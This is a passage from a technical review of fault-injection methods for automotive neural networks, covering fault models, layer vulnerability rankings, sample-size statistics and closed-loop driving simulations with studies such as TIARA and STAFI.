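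The simulations took more than three million computer hours and produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption, which together contained 600 million wrong values.

| Type of wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Set to zero | 50.68% |
| Infinity or NaN | 1.01% |
| Other wrong values | 48.31% |

Of the other wrong values, fewer than 40% differed from the correct value in just one bit. Flips were most common in the low bits and rarest in the exponent of floating-point numbers, where flips caused almost all the harm in the single-flip tests described earlier. An injector that flips one of 32 bits at random will hit the exponent more often than these faults did, never produce the multi-bit errors, and rarely produce a zero.

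The error pattern also depended on which circuit was faulty. Control faults often corrupted 20% to 75% of a multiprocessor's output, and most of the wrong values were zeros. Faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted fewer values, but these units take up most of the chip's area, so they contain most of the possible faults. Errors often recurred at regular intervals, such as every eighth or sixteenth memory address, because groups of threads share the same circuits.

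The percentages are shares of wrong values, not of faults, so a control fault that corrupts 10,000 results counts 10,000 times as much as an arithmetic fault that changes one. The share of zeros may also depend on the test set-up. The output memory initially contained zeros, so a zero could mean that the chip never wrote a result there. A network in a car may reuse memory, so a missing write could leave an old activation there instead.

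It is also unclear how far the results apply to cars, because Tung and colleagues tested only permanent faults, used a data-centre GPU and did not run a neural network. They argue that other defects, such as short circuits between wires, would spread along the same paths and leave similar patterns, but they did not simulate these defects. A soft error in the same circuits would disturb only one operation.

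Because of this difference in duration, zeros from a permanent fault could do more harm than they did in the 2022 test of YOLOv3. That test zeroed one result in each of 32 threads, once, and this seldom changed the output. A permanent control fault could zero much of a layer in every frame, and the zeros would often pass a range check because zero is a normal activation.

Software can imitate a permanent fault by repeating the error wherever the program uses the damaged circuit. *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022) describes a version of NVBitFI that does this by adding an error after every matching instruction. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues derived their errors from gate-level simulations of a GPU's scheduler, instruction fetcher and decoder. They sorted the effects into 13 types, such as running the wrong operation or switching off a thread, and injected 11 of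 them into 15 programs on a real GPU. On average, 84.2% of the injected errors corrupted the output or stopped the program. For YOLOv3, the figure was at or near 100% for most error types.

### How the fault model changes the choice of countermeasure

A countermeasure can look excellent if the test contains only the faults it was built to stop. If engineers inject single flips into protected memory, ECC corrects all of them and the network appears safe. In the neutron beam tests, the same kind of protection did not stop the critical errors that came from other circuits. Similarly, a check for infinities and NaNs would look effective against flips in the top exponent bit, but infinities and NaNs made up only about 1% of the corruption in NVIDIA's simulations.

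The fault model also affects where designers add protection. In the systolic array that Tonetto and colleagues simulated, each unit passes a control bit to the unit below it. A fault in this bit corrupts the rest of the column, so faults in the upper rows do more damage. A designer with a limited budget should protect those rows first, but tests that only inject faults into weights or activations would not reveal this.

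Simple fault models are still common. *TreeFI* (2026), a method for reducing the number of injections, uses single bit flips, and its stated aim does not include judging whether they are realistic. Single bit flips are reasonable for comparing sampling methods. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) uses injection to decide how to divide a network between devices, corrupting values chosen independently of one another. Such a test cannot show how a device would handle a corrupted row or tile, and accounting for those faults could change the preferred division.

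The fault model must therefore match both the chip and the kind of fault. These are reasonable starting points:

| Fault | Error to inject | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Soft error in weight memory without ECC | Flipped bits in a stored weight | Until the next reload |
| Soft error in a GPU arithmetic unit | One wrong result, with its size drawn from RTL data | One operation |
| Soft error in a GPU scheduler | Random values or zeros across a warp or tile | One operation |
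| Soft error in a systolic array | A flipped register or control bit in an RTL model of the array | One block of the calculation |
| Permanent fault in an arithmetic unit | Multi-bit errors in the results of that unit | Every use, in every frame |
| Permanent fault in control logic | Zeroed blocks, missing writes or wrong instructions | Every use, in every frame |

A team can choose and test its fault models in five steps:

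1. List the chip's main circuits, such as weight memory, arithmetic units and schedulers. For each one, note the existing protection and the estimated rates of soft errors and permanent faults.
2. Obtain the error patterns for each circuit. The best source is the supplier's own gate-level or RTL simulation. If the supplier will not share it, published results for a similar design are the next best choice.
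3. Inject each pattern at the highest level that can reproduce it. Weight errors need only software, while a fault in a systolic array's control bits needs a model of the array. Use the same network, number format and compiled program as the car, and enough injections for a reliable estimate.
4. Multiply the chance of a critical error by the fault rate of each circuit, then add up the results. Where possible, compare the total for soft errors with a beam test. Count crashes separately, because instruction-level injection misses most of them.
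5. Compare the candidate countermeasures under every plausible fault model. If the same one performs best each time, the remaining uncertainty matters little for the choice. If the order changes, find out which pattern is more common on the chip before paying for either countermeasure.

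## Ranking the parts of the network by vulnerability

Once a team has chosen its fault models, it can measure which parts of the network most often turn a fault into a lost or phantom object. A part's *vulnerability* is the probability that a fault in it causes a critical SDC. *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor to evaluate object detection reliability in GPUs* (Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech, 2018) uses a similar measure, the *layer vulnerability factor*, which is the number of silent errors divided by the number of faults injected into the layer. The paper counts serious errors, such as missed pedestrians, separately.

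A ranking takes five steps:

1. Choose the unit to rank: layers, feature maps, filters, single weights or bits.
2. Inject faults into each unit separately, using the error patterns from the fault model and a representative set of images.
3. Count the critical SDCs and divide by the number of injections. This gives the unit's vulnerability.
4. Multiply the vulnerability by the rate at which faults strike the unit. This gives the unit's contribution to the failure rate.
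5. Sort the units by contribution.

Layers are the easiest unit to work with, but one layer can contain both fragile and robust filters. Single activations are too fine, because an activation that matters when a pedestrian stands on the left may be irrelevant when the pedestrian is on the right. *HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses feature maps. A filter detects the same pattern across the whole image, so its importance depends less on where the object is. Across the image classifiers tested, just under a third of the feature maps accounted for 76% of the vulnerability on average. Rankings of single weights or bits are mainly useful for protecting memory.

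Ranking units one at a time also keeps the work manageable. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, considered finding the five most fragile layers of a 153-layer network by testing every possible group of five. At 20 seconds per group, this would take about 420 years. If only one fault occurs at a time, the layers' contributions add up, so a team can measure each layer once.

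### Why a large, robust layer can matter more than a small, fragile one

Mahmoud and colleagues calculate a feature map's contribution by multiplying two probabilities. The *origination probability* is the chance that a fault starts in that map, and the *propagation probability* is the chance that the error then corrupts the network's output. They assume that the chip protects its memory, so most faults start in the arithmetic. They therefore set the origination probability equal to the map's share of all multiply-and-add operations.

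In *Selective Hardening of CNNs based on Layer Vulnerability Estimation*, Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues instead used each layer's share of the run time, because the layers run one after another on the same GPU. One test case was a small network from the company Comma that calculates a steering angle from a camera image. They counted a result as unusable if the angle was wrong by 5° or more.

| | Third convolutional layer | Final bias layer |
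|---|---|---|
| Chance that a fault corrupts the layer's output | 43% | 47% |
| Chance that a corrupted output makes the angle unusable | 27% | 92% |
| Share of run time | 35% | 0.06% |
| Product of the three | 4.1% | 0.027% |

The final layer is far more fragile than the convolutional layer, but it runs for only 0.15 ms of the network's 243 ms, so the convolutional layer contributes about 150 times as many failures. If the GPU's arithmetic had a total fault rate of 1,000 FIT, the convolutional layer would account for 41 FIT and the final layer for 0.27 FIT. Protecting the final layer may still be worthwhile because it adds so little overhead, but it would hardly change the total failure rate.

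The right measure of a layer's exposure depends on the type of fault. For soft errors in stored weights, it is the number of bits the layer occupies. The injection tool described in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) can choose layers at random in proportion to their size, so large layers receive more faults. In that case, the number of failures caused by faults in each layer already reflects its exposure, and multiplying by size would count exposure twice.

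### How many faults to inject

Injecting every possible fault is rarely feasible, so engineers test a random sample. *Statistical Fault Injection* introduced a way to calculate how large the sample must be for a given margin of error and level of confidence. The usual formula is

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

Here n is the number of faults to inject, N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error and p is the expected failure rate. The constant t is 1.96 for 95% confidence and 2.58 for 99%. When N is very large, the formula reduces to n ≈ t² × p × (1 − p) / e².

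The product p × (1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so this is the safe choice if nothing is known about the failure rate. A margin of 1.1 percentage points at 95% confidence then requires about 7,900 faults. If the team expects a failure rate of 6%, it needs only about 1,790 faults, and at 5.7% about 1,700. The smaller sample is adequate only if the expected rate is roughly right. If the true rate were 20%, 1,700 faults would give a margin of 1.9 points instead of 1.1.

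A margin of 1.1 points may also be too wide to be useful. The rates that Qutub and colleagues measured for activation flips differed by at most 1.4 points between detectors, so the margin would cover most of those differences. *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, by Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, gives a more extreme example, in which an estimate of 0.16% has a margin of 5 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 5.16%.

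Narrower margins require more fault injections. For a margin of 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence, the formula requires about 960,000 faults if the failure rate p is assumed to be 50%, but about 19,000 if it is near 0.5%. Ruospo and colleagues therefore start with a small sample, estimate the failure rate, and add faults until the margin is narrow enough. For a margin of 0.01 points, this took about 66% fewer injections than assuming 50% for one image classifier, and about 90% fewer for another.

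### Why one sample for the whole network cannot rank its layers

A random sample of faults from the whole network gives a valid estimate of the overall failure rate, but very few of those faults fall in small layers. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues show this in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* for ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 17 million possible stuck-bit faults in its weights. Estimating the overall failure rate to within 1 percentage point at 99% confidence requires 16,625 faults. Only 27 of these fall in the first layer, so the margin of error there is about 25 points, which is too wide to tell whether that layer is the most fragile in the network or one of the most robust.

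Comparing layers requires applying the formula to each one separately, which means injecting 307,650 faults for ResNet-20. Comparing every bit position in every layer requires almost 4.9 million. Ruospo and colleagues cut this to 207,837 by estimating p for each bit position from the average change that a flip makes to the weights. The lowest fraction bits hardly change a weight, so they need few injections. The researchers also tested all 17 million faults, which took about 37 days and confirmed the sample estimates.

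*TreeFI* also takes the original values into account. It divides each layer's values into ranges within which a given bit flip makes a similar change. It injects more faults into ranges that are common or whose effect is hard to predict, then weights each range in the final estimate by how often it occurs. For activations in the small classifier ResNet8, this took 34,934 injections, compared with 740,354 for an earlier statistical method, and the errors stayed within the target of 1 point when checked against all 9.4 million possible faults.

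Poor sampling can hide weaknesses in larger networks as well. In *A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks*, Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez (2023) found that a purely random campaign and a badly designed statistical one both missed critical aspects of U-Net, which labels every pixel. A properly designed campaign needed only 0.07% of the possible faults to measure each layer and bit position to within 1 point at 99% confidence.

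### Measuring the change in loss

Most injections do not change the network's answer, so counting wrong answers wastes much of the information in each run. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed measuring the change in *cross-entropy loss*, a quantity that training tries to minimise. For one image, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. They average the absolute change over all injections into a feature map:

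Δloss = Σ |loss without fault − loss with fault| / (number of injections)

Suppose a fault in a feature map lowers the probability of the correct class, "pedestrian", from 0.90 to 0.60. The network still gives the right answer, so counting misclassifications would miss the effect. But the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, which shows that the feature map affects the decision. A slightly larger error or a less clear image might have changed the answer.

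Every injection contributes to the average, so the ranking stabilizes after fewer injections. For the classifier ResNet50, 256 injections per feature map gave almost the same ranking as 2,048.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared two methods of ranking feature maps by vulnerability, one based on the change in loss and the other on counting misclassifications. For each method, they sorted the feature maps from most to least vulnerable and kept a running total of their shares of the total vulnerability. On average, the loss method's curve came within 0.4 percentage points of the baseline curve, and the misclassification method's within 0.6. This comparison slightly favours the loss method, because the baseline was also the change in loss, measured on different images. But in a separate test on the classifier AlexNet, with up to 12,288 injections per feature map, the two methods converged on similar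 rankings.

All of these networks were image classifiers. A detector's loss usually combines errors in position, size, class and confidence, so a fault that moves every box by a few pixels could raise the loss without making the detector miss any object. A team can still use the loss to find likely weak points, then count missed and phantom objects for the parts near the top of the ranking.

### The Taylor score

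A *gradient* is the rate at which the loss changes when a weight or activation changes slightly. Training software can compute the gradients of all weights in one backward pass through the network, so a gradient-based ranking needs no fault injection.

The *Taylor score* of a weight combines its gradient with its value. If w is the weight, g its gradient and δ the change that a fault makes to it, the first-order Taylor approximation is

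loss(w + δ) ≈ loss(w) + δ × g

A fault that sets the weight to zero makes δ = −w, so the loss changes by about −wg. A fault that flips the sign makes δ = −2w, so the loss changes by about −2wg. Both changes are proportional to wg. Squaring wg removes the sign and gives the score (w × g)². *HASHTAG* (2021), a study of deliberate bit-flip attacks, derives the score from the sign-flip case and uses it to find the most sensitive layers.

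| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value w | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gradient g | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Taylor score (w × g)² | 0.0016 | 0.0036 |
| Estimated size of loss change if the sign flips | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Estimated size of loss change if w changes by 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

Weight B has the higher score although it is much smaller. A team can rank filters or layers by adding up the scores within each one. It should square the values for each image, or small batch of images, before averaging, because positive and negative gradients from different images largely cancel out in a trained network.

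The last row shows why the score suits only some faults. In the 8-bit format described earlier, flipping the top bit changes any weight by 1.0, so the estimated harm depends only on the gradient, and B is 12 times as sensitive as A instead of 1.5 times. The approximation fails for a flip in the top exponent bit of an FP32 weight, because the change is too large for the gradient at the original value to predict the result. A weight near zero can get a negligible score even though the flip would make it enormous.

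Evidence on how well the Taylor score agrees with injection is mostly indirect. Mahmoud and colleagues tested six measures that need no injection. The plain gradient performed best, with an average gap of 6.7 percentage points from the baseline. The measure most like the Taylor score, which multiplies squared activations by squared gradients, was less accurate on average. For ResNet50, the gradient took 2.5 hours and injection took 35.5, but the gradient's gap was more than ten times that of the loss method.

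*Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) ranks weights by *relevance*, a score that divides the network's output among the weights that contributed to it. Flipping bits in the highest-ranked weights of the classifier VGG16 reduced accuracy more than flipping bits in the largest weights or in random ones. A measure of a weight's effect on the output is therefore a better guide to how critical the weight is than its size. But such measures are best used to narrow down the list of parts to test, with fault injection deciding the final order.

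### Which layers are most vulnerable?

In their 2018 tests of the detector YOLO, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that most silent errors came from convolutional layers. Vulnerability fell in the layers just before a *max-pooling* layer, which keeps only the largest of every four values and so discards many errors. Vulnerability rose again in the layers after the max-pooling layer. Faults injected into the two fully connected layers at the end caused no silent errors.

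This is the opposite of the result for Comma's steering network, where the final layer was the most fragile. One likely reason is that the steering network's last layer sets the angle directly, so nothing after it can mask an error. The YOLO result is also of limited use for newer detectors, many of which have no fully connected layers.

For segmentation, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues injected 1,550 faults into each group of parameters in a U-Net trained on driving scenes. U-Net has an *encoder*, which reduces the image to small feature maps, and a *decoder*, which expands them again. *Skip connections* carry early feature maps directly from the encoder to the decoder. In FP32, encoder weights were more sensitive than decoder weights, partly because errors could travel along the skip connections as well as through the deeper layers. The deepest layers, in the middle of the network, had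 little effect on the output.

The most sensitive parameters were the *gammas*, the factors by which batch-normalisation layers scale each channel. Many gammas lie between 1 and 2, where flipping the top exponent bit gives a NaN that spreads through the network. But software can easily detect a NaN, so these failures need not be silent. Gammas are also rare, since each channel has only one, while a 3×3 filter that reads 32 channels has 288 weights. Ranking parameters by their contribution to silent failures could therefore place gammas much lower.

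In *TreeFI*'s exhaustive test of ResNet8, an image classifier, the first three layers had the highest failure rates. Early layers are also important in U-Net, but this is not a general rule. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which the resilience of layers differed by a factor of up to 2,781, and another that reached a different conclusion.

Results for vision transformers are harder to turn into advice. *TreeFI* fully analyzes the activations of the small transformer DeiT-Tiny in 6 hours 42 minutes, while an earlier method needed 111 hours for the first three layers alone. The two methods showed similar trends in those layers, but the paper focuses on speed and does not identify the weakest type of layer. It also simulates faults by flipping bits in software, and Tonetto and colleagues found such flips about 11 times as harmful to a small DeiT model as faults in a simulated accelerator.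 A team using a transformer should therefore rank the parts of its own network.

### Why rankings change

The measured effect of a fault depends on the test images. The last layer of the U-Net has one bias for each of six classes. Flipping the top exponent bit of a negative bias stops the network from ever choosing that class, which has no effect on an image that does not contain it. Flipping the same bit of a positive bias makes the network choose that class everywhere. In the test images, one such flip mislabelled 4.4% of pixels and another 84%, depending on how common the class was. *DEAR-CNN* describes the choice of images as a significant challenge in fault-injection tests.

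**Number format.** The vulnerability ranking changed when Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues converted the U-Net from FP32 to 8-bit weights and 32-bit integer biases. Faults in weights hardly mattered outside the first layer, and encoder biases became more sensitive than decoder biases, the reverse of the FP32 result. Huang and colleagues note that doubling the range an 8-bit format covers also doubles the average error from a bit flip.

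Removing 99% of the U-Net's parameters raised error rates most in the encoder layers that lost the most filters, because fewer of the remaining weights were irrelevant. Merging batch normalisation into the preceding layer, a common way to speed up a network, removed the sensitive gammas but made convolutional biases more sensitive. A ranking made before these steps may not apply to the network in the car.

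The ranking of layers can change with the chip. A different processor can change each layer's share of the run time, and error-correcting code can remove most memory faults from the total. In a systolic array, a fault's effect also depends on the row where it starts, which a ranking of layers would not show.

Mahmoud and colleagues got almost identical vulnerability rankings of feature maps whether they injected random floating-point values, random 8-bit values or single bit flips. However, each fault corrupted just one activation and kept it within a limited range, so the result does not cover larger errors such as a zeroed tile.

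Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found a much bigger change in an older pedestrian detector that does not use a neural network. When they wrote random values into program variables, 20% of the faults in the image-resizing step caused silent errors, and all of these errors were serious. When they instead injected faults into registers or the results of machine instructions, none of the errors from that step affected detection. The serious errors had all come from overwriting a colour value, which the lower-level faults did not change directly.

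### Testing whether a ranking is stable

Sampling error alone can change the ranking. Suppose a team injects 1,700 faults into each of two layers and finds vulnerabilities of 3% and 2%. The margin of error on that 1-point difference is about 1.05 points at 95% confidence, so the true order is uncertain. With 7,900 faults per layer, the margin falls to about 0.5 points and the difference is clear. Published results can have the same problem. If Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues spread their 1,550 faults evenly over the 12 bit positions they tested, each position received about 129. The margin for one bit in one group of parameters could then be as large as 9 points, so small peaks may be due to chance.

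A simple test is to repeat the campaign with different random faults. *TreeFI* did this 15 times for ResNet8 and compared each result with that of an exhaustive campaign. The team should then repeat the ranking with separate sets of images, such as city streets, motorways and night scenes, and with every plausible fault model. All tests should use the compressed network in its final number format.

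The exact order matters less than which parts end up in the protected group. A team can check the group by choosing it using one set of images and measuring how many of the failures it covers on another, much as Mahmoud and colleagues did. If the group covers 90% of failures in the first set and 88% in the second, changes of order within it are unimportant. If coverage drops to 60% at night, the group is missing parts that matter in the dark. The team can then add night scenes to the first set in proportion to how often the car drives at night, or protect enough parts to reach the required coverage in every condition.

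## Testing which faults matter to the moving car

The rankings so far come from networks that process fixed images, where a fault can change a label or a box but doesn't affect the next image. In a moving car, an error in the network's estimate of lane position changes the steering, so the car shifts in its lane and the camera records the road from a different place. The controller may correct the shift within a second, or the car may cross the line. Engineers find out which happens by letting the faulty network drive a simulated car. This is called *closed-loop testing* because the network's output affects its own later inputs.

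### How a moving car absorbs an error

Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, injected random faults into driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. They ran 5,000 experiments over several weeks, and none of the faults made the car unsafe. Only 1.93% of single bit flips in the graphics processor led to wrong steering, throttle or brake commands, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35% of injections crashed or froze the software, and a backup computer would have to handle those failures.

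Part of the explanation is that the software recalculated its commands 60 to 100 times a second, so a soft error in one calculation had little time to reach the wheels before a new result replaced it. Filters that combine sensor readings over time also reduced the effect of a single wrong value, and the controller smoothed out sudden changes.

The traffic also matters. Jha and colleagues measure the remaining margin as the *safety potential*:

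δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. The car is safe as long as the difference, δ = d_safe − d_stop, is positive. In one simulated motorway scene, another car changed lanes and cut δ from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car could no longer stop in time. With the original 20-metre margin, the same fault would probably have been harmless.

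Recalculation does not correct a flipped weight, so the car depends on the controller to keep correcting its position. This can work if the fault disturbs only some images or shifts the detected lane by a small, steady amount. It fails if the error grows as the car drifts, because each correction is based on a worse measurement.

### Driving with YOLOP's worst weights

Hegde and colleagues tested flipped weights in a closed loop with a two-step method called TIARA. Simulating a drive takes much longer than processing a few images, so they first used still images to choose which faults to test in simulated drives.

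In the *static* step, they flipped the most significant bit of each of YOLOP's 7.94 million weights, one at a time, and ran the network on three frames from each driving scenario. The resulting lane centre differed from the fault-free one by at most 4 centimetres on a straight road, 50 centimetres on a winding road, and 1.3 metres when another car cut in and hid part of the lane markings.

The *dynamic* step tested the 1,000 worst faults for each scenario. In each drive, the faulty network steered a simulated car for 23 seconds, or 460 frames, with the fault present throughout. The nine scenarios combined three roads with daylight, night and rain, making 9,000 drives in total.

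The main test was lane centring at 12 km/h. Hegde and colleagues counted a steering error as critical if the wheel turned more than 1.5 times as far as in the fault-free drive. The table shows the share of faults that caused a critical error and the number that made the car leave its lane.

| Weather | Straight road | Winding road | Car cutting in | Lane departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.5% | 0.5% | 12.6% | 2 |
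| Night | 0.9% | 0.8% | 70.2% | 3 |
| Rain | 3.8% | 2.3% | 35.1% | 9 |

The steering limit is much stricter on some roads than others. At night with a car cutting in, the fault-free drive needed a steering angle of only 0.05 radians, so any angle above 0.075 radians, or about 4°, counted as critical. On the winding road in daylight, the limit was about 100°. The strict limit only partly explains the high figure at night, because around 60% of the faults there turned the wheel by more than 1.5 radians, or 86°.

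Very few of these steering errors took the car out of its lane. In one drive, a fault pushed the steering angle to 45 times its fault-free value after 6.75 seconds. The car's offset in the lane peaked 2.4 seconds later, and the controller then brought the car back. Rain was the most dangerous condition. Hegde and colleagues attribute this to water droplets disturbing the camera image in addition to the fault.

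The paper reports that 0.2% to 0.9% of the faults caused critical failures, which matches its counts of 2, 3 and 9 lane departures if each is out of 1,000 faults. However, the tests in each type of weather covered three roads and therefore 3,000 drives. If the counts are totals for all three roads, the shares are only 0.07% to 0.3%. In either case, the shares apply only to the worst faults from the static step. The paper's conclusion describes them as shares of all possible faults, which would be far too pessimistic.

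The peak accelerations are also doubtful. The highest sideways acceleration was 13.94 m/s², but at 12 km/h this would require the car to turn with a radius of 0.8 metres. The lane departures are a more reliable measure of danger.

Hegde and colleagues also tested an emergency lane-keeping function at 60 km/h. The car drifted sideways at 0.3 metres per second, and the function intervened when the car came within half a metre of the line, about 1.7 seconds before it would cross. In daylight, two of the high-impact faults prevented the correction and let the car leave its lane, but none of the low-impact faults did.

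### Why the head layers stood out

On still images, faults affected the lane position if they were in the backbone, the first layers of the neck or the head that marks lane lines. Faults in layers 15 to 33 had no effect in any scenario.

The ranking changed once the car was moving. Faults in the head layers caused the largest changes in steering and sideways acceleration, while the controller absorbed most of the errors from the backbone and neck. This is likely because few or no later layers can dilute an error in the head before the lane-fitting software uses the result.

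Hegde and colleagues therefore name the head layers as the main candidates for hardening. They do not test any countermeasure, so their results do not show how many lane departures hardening would prevent or how much it would slow the network down.

The finding that faults in layers 15 to 33 are harmless applies only to lane keeping. Many of these layers help detect objects and mark drivable road, and the two functions tested did not use those outputs. A fault in these layers could still keep an emergency braking system from detecting a pedestrian. A team that left them unprotected because of the lane tests could expose a function with a stricter ASIL to faults.

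In *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, Munir (2026) also found that lane-line marking was the most sensitive of YOLOP's outputs. He added random noise to single weights and to groups of weights, in patterns meant to imitate hardware faults. Errors along a row, or scattered in a pattern like shattered glass, did much more damage than errors in single weights. Munir did not test these patterns in a moving car, so it is unclear how many of them a controller could compensate for. TIARA's tests used single flips, so they may understate the danger from faults that corrupt several weights together.

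### Checking TIARA against random faults and real hardware

TIARA's static step is useful only if it discards the right faults. Hegde and colleagues checked this with 200 faults that the static step had classed as high-impact, 200 as low-impact and 200 as harmless. In daylight drives with all three sets, the low-impact and harmless faults produced almost the same results, which were close to those of fault-free driving. The high-impact faults caused peak sideways accelerations more than ten times as large.

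They also compared TIARA with random sampling, using 1,692 faults for each method. The random sample covered the whole network, while TIARA skipped the layers where faults had shown no effect on still images. Skipping them removed about 41% of the drives and cut the computing time from 56.4 to 33.2 hours.

| Road, in daylight | Critical steering effects, random sampling | Critical steering effects, TIARA |
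|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.21% | 0.24% |
| Winding | 55.23% | 58.92% |
| Car cutting in | 3.29% | 3.37% |

Hegde and colleagues report a difference of up to 14%, which is the relative change from 0.21% to 0.24%. With 1,692 faults per method, this gap could easily be due to chance. The percentages must also be based on a different definition of "critical" from the earlier table, where even the worst faults exceeded the steering limit in only 0.5% of daylight drives on the winding road.

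The main benefit in this comparison is therefore the time saved, but the 33.2 hours cannot include the static step, which took about 735 hours per scenario on a single processor core, or 73 hours on a cluster. Random sampling would be faster for a team that only wants an overall failure rate. The static step is worthwhile if the team also needs to know which layers and weights are dangerous.

The paper's headline saving compares TIARA with driving every one of the 7.94 million faults through all nine scenarios. The abstract gives a 43.2-fold reduction, while the detailed calculation gives 39.8 to 42.3. The hours in the paper work out as follows:

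- Driving every fault would take 264,430 to 287,856 hours.
- TIARA took about 6,651 hours.
- The saving is therefore between 39.8-fold and 43.3-fold, so 42.3 is probably a misprint.

For a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, Hegde and colleagues ran YOLOP on an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, an embedded computer, and the controller on a separate real-time machine. A simulator supplied the camera images and moved the car. They tested five high-impact and five low-impact faults in daylight. Two caused lane departures, the same number as in simulation. For the high-impact faults, the average steering angle was about 19% larger on the hardware than in simulation.

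Ten runs are too few to estimate a failure rate. The test does show that the results hold under real processing delays and communication between computers. But the researchers still injected the faults through software, so they did not establish that a real defect in the Jetson would act like a flipped weight.

The most important limitation of the lane-centring results is the car's low speed. At 20 frames per second, the car moves 17 centimetres between frames at 12 km/h, but would move 1.4 metres at 100 km/h. Hegde and colleagues expect more failures at higher speeds. Their controller was also simple, calculating the steering angle directly from the latest lane offset. A production controller that smooths its input might be less affected by brief errors, but it could also react more slowly to a real drift.

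### Choosing the fault and the moment

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the most dangerous faults in OpenPilot, Comma's open-source driver-assistance software, using the driving simulator CARLA. Their method, STAFI, uses recorded drives to search for faults in the network's weights that strongly change the path it predicts. It then introduces these faults when the simulated car has little room for error, such as when it is close to the vehicle in front.

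The car started at 35 mph, 50 metres behind another vehicle. The four scenarios were a curve, a slowdown at an intersection, a full stop and a car cutting in. Each fault flipped two bits, which common error-correcting codes can detect but not correct. For each method, the researchers ran 400 simulations of up to a minute.

| Choice of weights | Timing | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
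|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Among the 20 highest Taylor scores | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Search for effect on the path | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Search for effect on the path | Risky moments | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Random faults were almost indistinguishable from no fault. Choosing the weights by their effect on the path made the largest difference, and choosing when to inject the fault increased it further. Timing may matter more than the table shows, because even the "random" times fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, when the car was moving fast and approaching the vehicle ahead.

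Faults that changed the steering became dangerous within 1.3 to 2.2 seconds on average. OpenPilot relies on the driver to supervise, but this interval leaves little time to notice the error and take over.

The Taylor score ranks weights by their value and gradient, but even among the 20 highest-ranked weights, random pairs of flips seldom caused a hazard. A weight can be important to the network's general accuracy even if no particular flip in it would steer the car off the road. However, all the comparison faults flipped only sign bits, while the search by Zhao and colleagues could also flip other bits. Some of the search's advantage may therefore come from this wider choice, and the results for random flips may underestimate the harm from flips in the exponent.

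The paper's headline claim is that STAFI uncovered 29.56 times as many critical faults as the best alternative. That figure is a ratio of hazard rates, not of the number of dangerous bits found. It comes from adding 42.25% and 76% to get 118.25%, then dividing by 4%, the total for the 20 highest Taylor scores.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a newer version of OpenPilot, which has a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. They used only two scenarios and chose faults to make the car accelerate. These faults still caused forward collisions in 27.5% of runs and lane departures in 50%. The weakness therefore affects more than one version of the software, but these rates are not comparable with those in the table.

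### The same error in different traffic

Closed-loop tests can also show which wrong outputs deserve the most attention. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* by Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) reports 18,356 simulations of a car crossing an intersection without traffic lights. The researchers changed the perception system's output directly, without simulating the fault behind it. Hiding a real vehicle from the controller raised the odds of a collision to 5.2 times the normal level, while adding a phantom raised them to 2.2 times.

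A metric that counts missed and phantom objects equally would therefore give the wrong priorities at this intersection. On a busy motorway, phantoms could be more dangerous than these results suggest.

The direction of the error mattered as much as its type. When Nascimento and colleagues rotated the perceived positions by 25° to the right, the odds of a collision rose to 7.2 times normal. The same rotation to the left had no significant effect, so a test using only leftward errors could have missed the danger. The researchers attribute the difference between left and right to the layout of the intersection and its traffic.

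Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, report similar differences between manoeuvres in tests of driving software on a Jetson computer. When the system lost 10% of its camera frames, it completed 94% of runs following another vehicle but only 55% of overtaking manoeuvres. If a countermeasure discards a frame whenever it detects an error, the car may therefore tolerate the loss on an open road but fail while overtaking.

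### Average failure rates and worst cases

TIARA and STAFI both concentrate on harmful faults, so neither gives the average failure rate that ISO 26262 targets require. To calculate that rate, a team needs each fault's chance of causing a hazard, averaged over roads, weather and traffic, weighted by how often the car encounters them.

Random fault injection can estimate this average, but it needs many drives. If a team injects 400 random faults, one per drive, and sees no accidents, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3 in 400, or 0.75% of faults, at 95% confidence. For the 5,200 FIT estimated earlier for YOLOP's unprotected weights, that means up to 39 FIT of faults that cause accidents, almost four times the ASIL D limit. Lowering this upper bound to 10 FIT would take about 1,560 accident-free drives, and more would be needed to leave part of that 10 FIT for the rest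 of the function.

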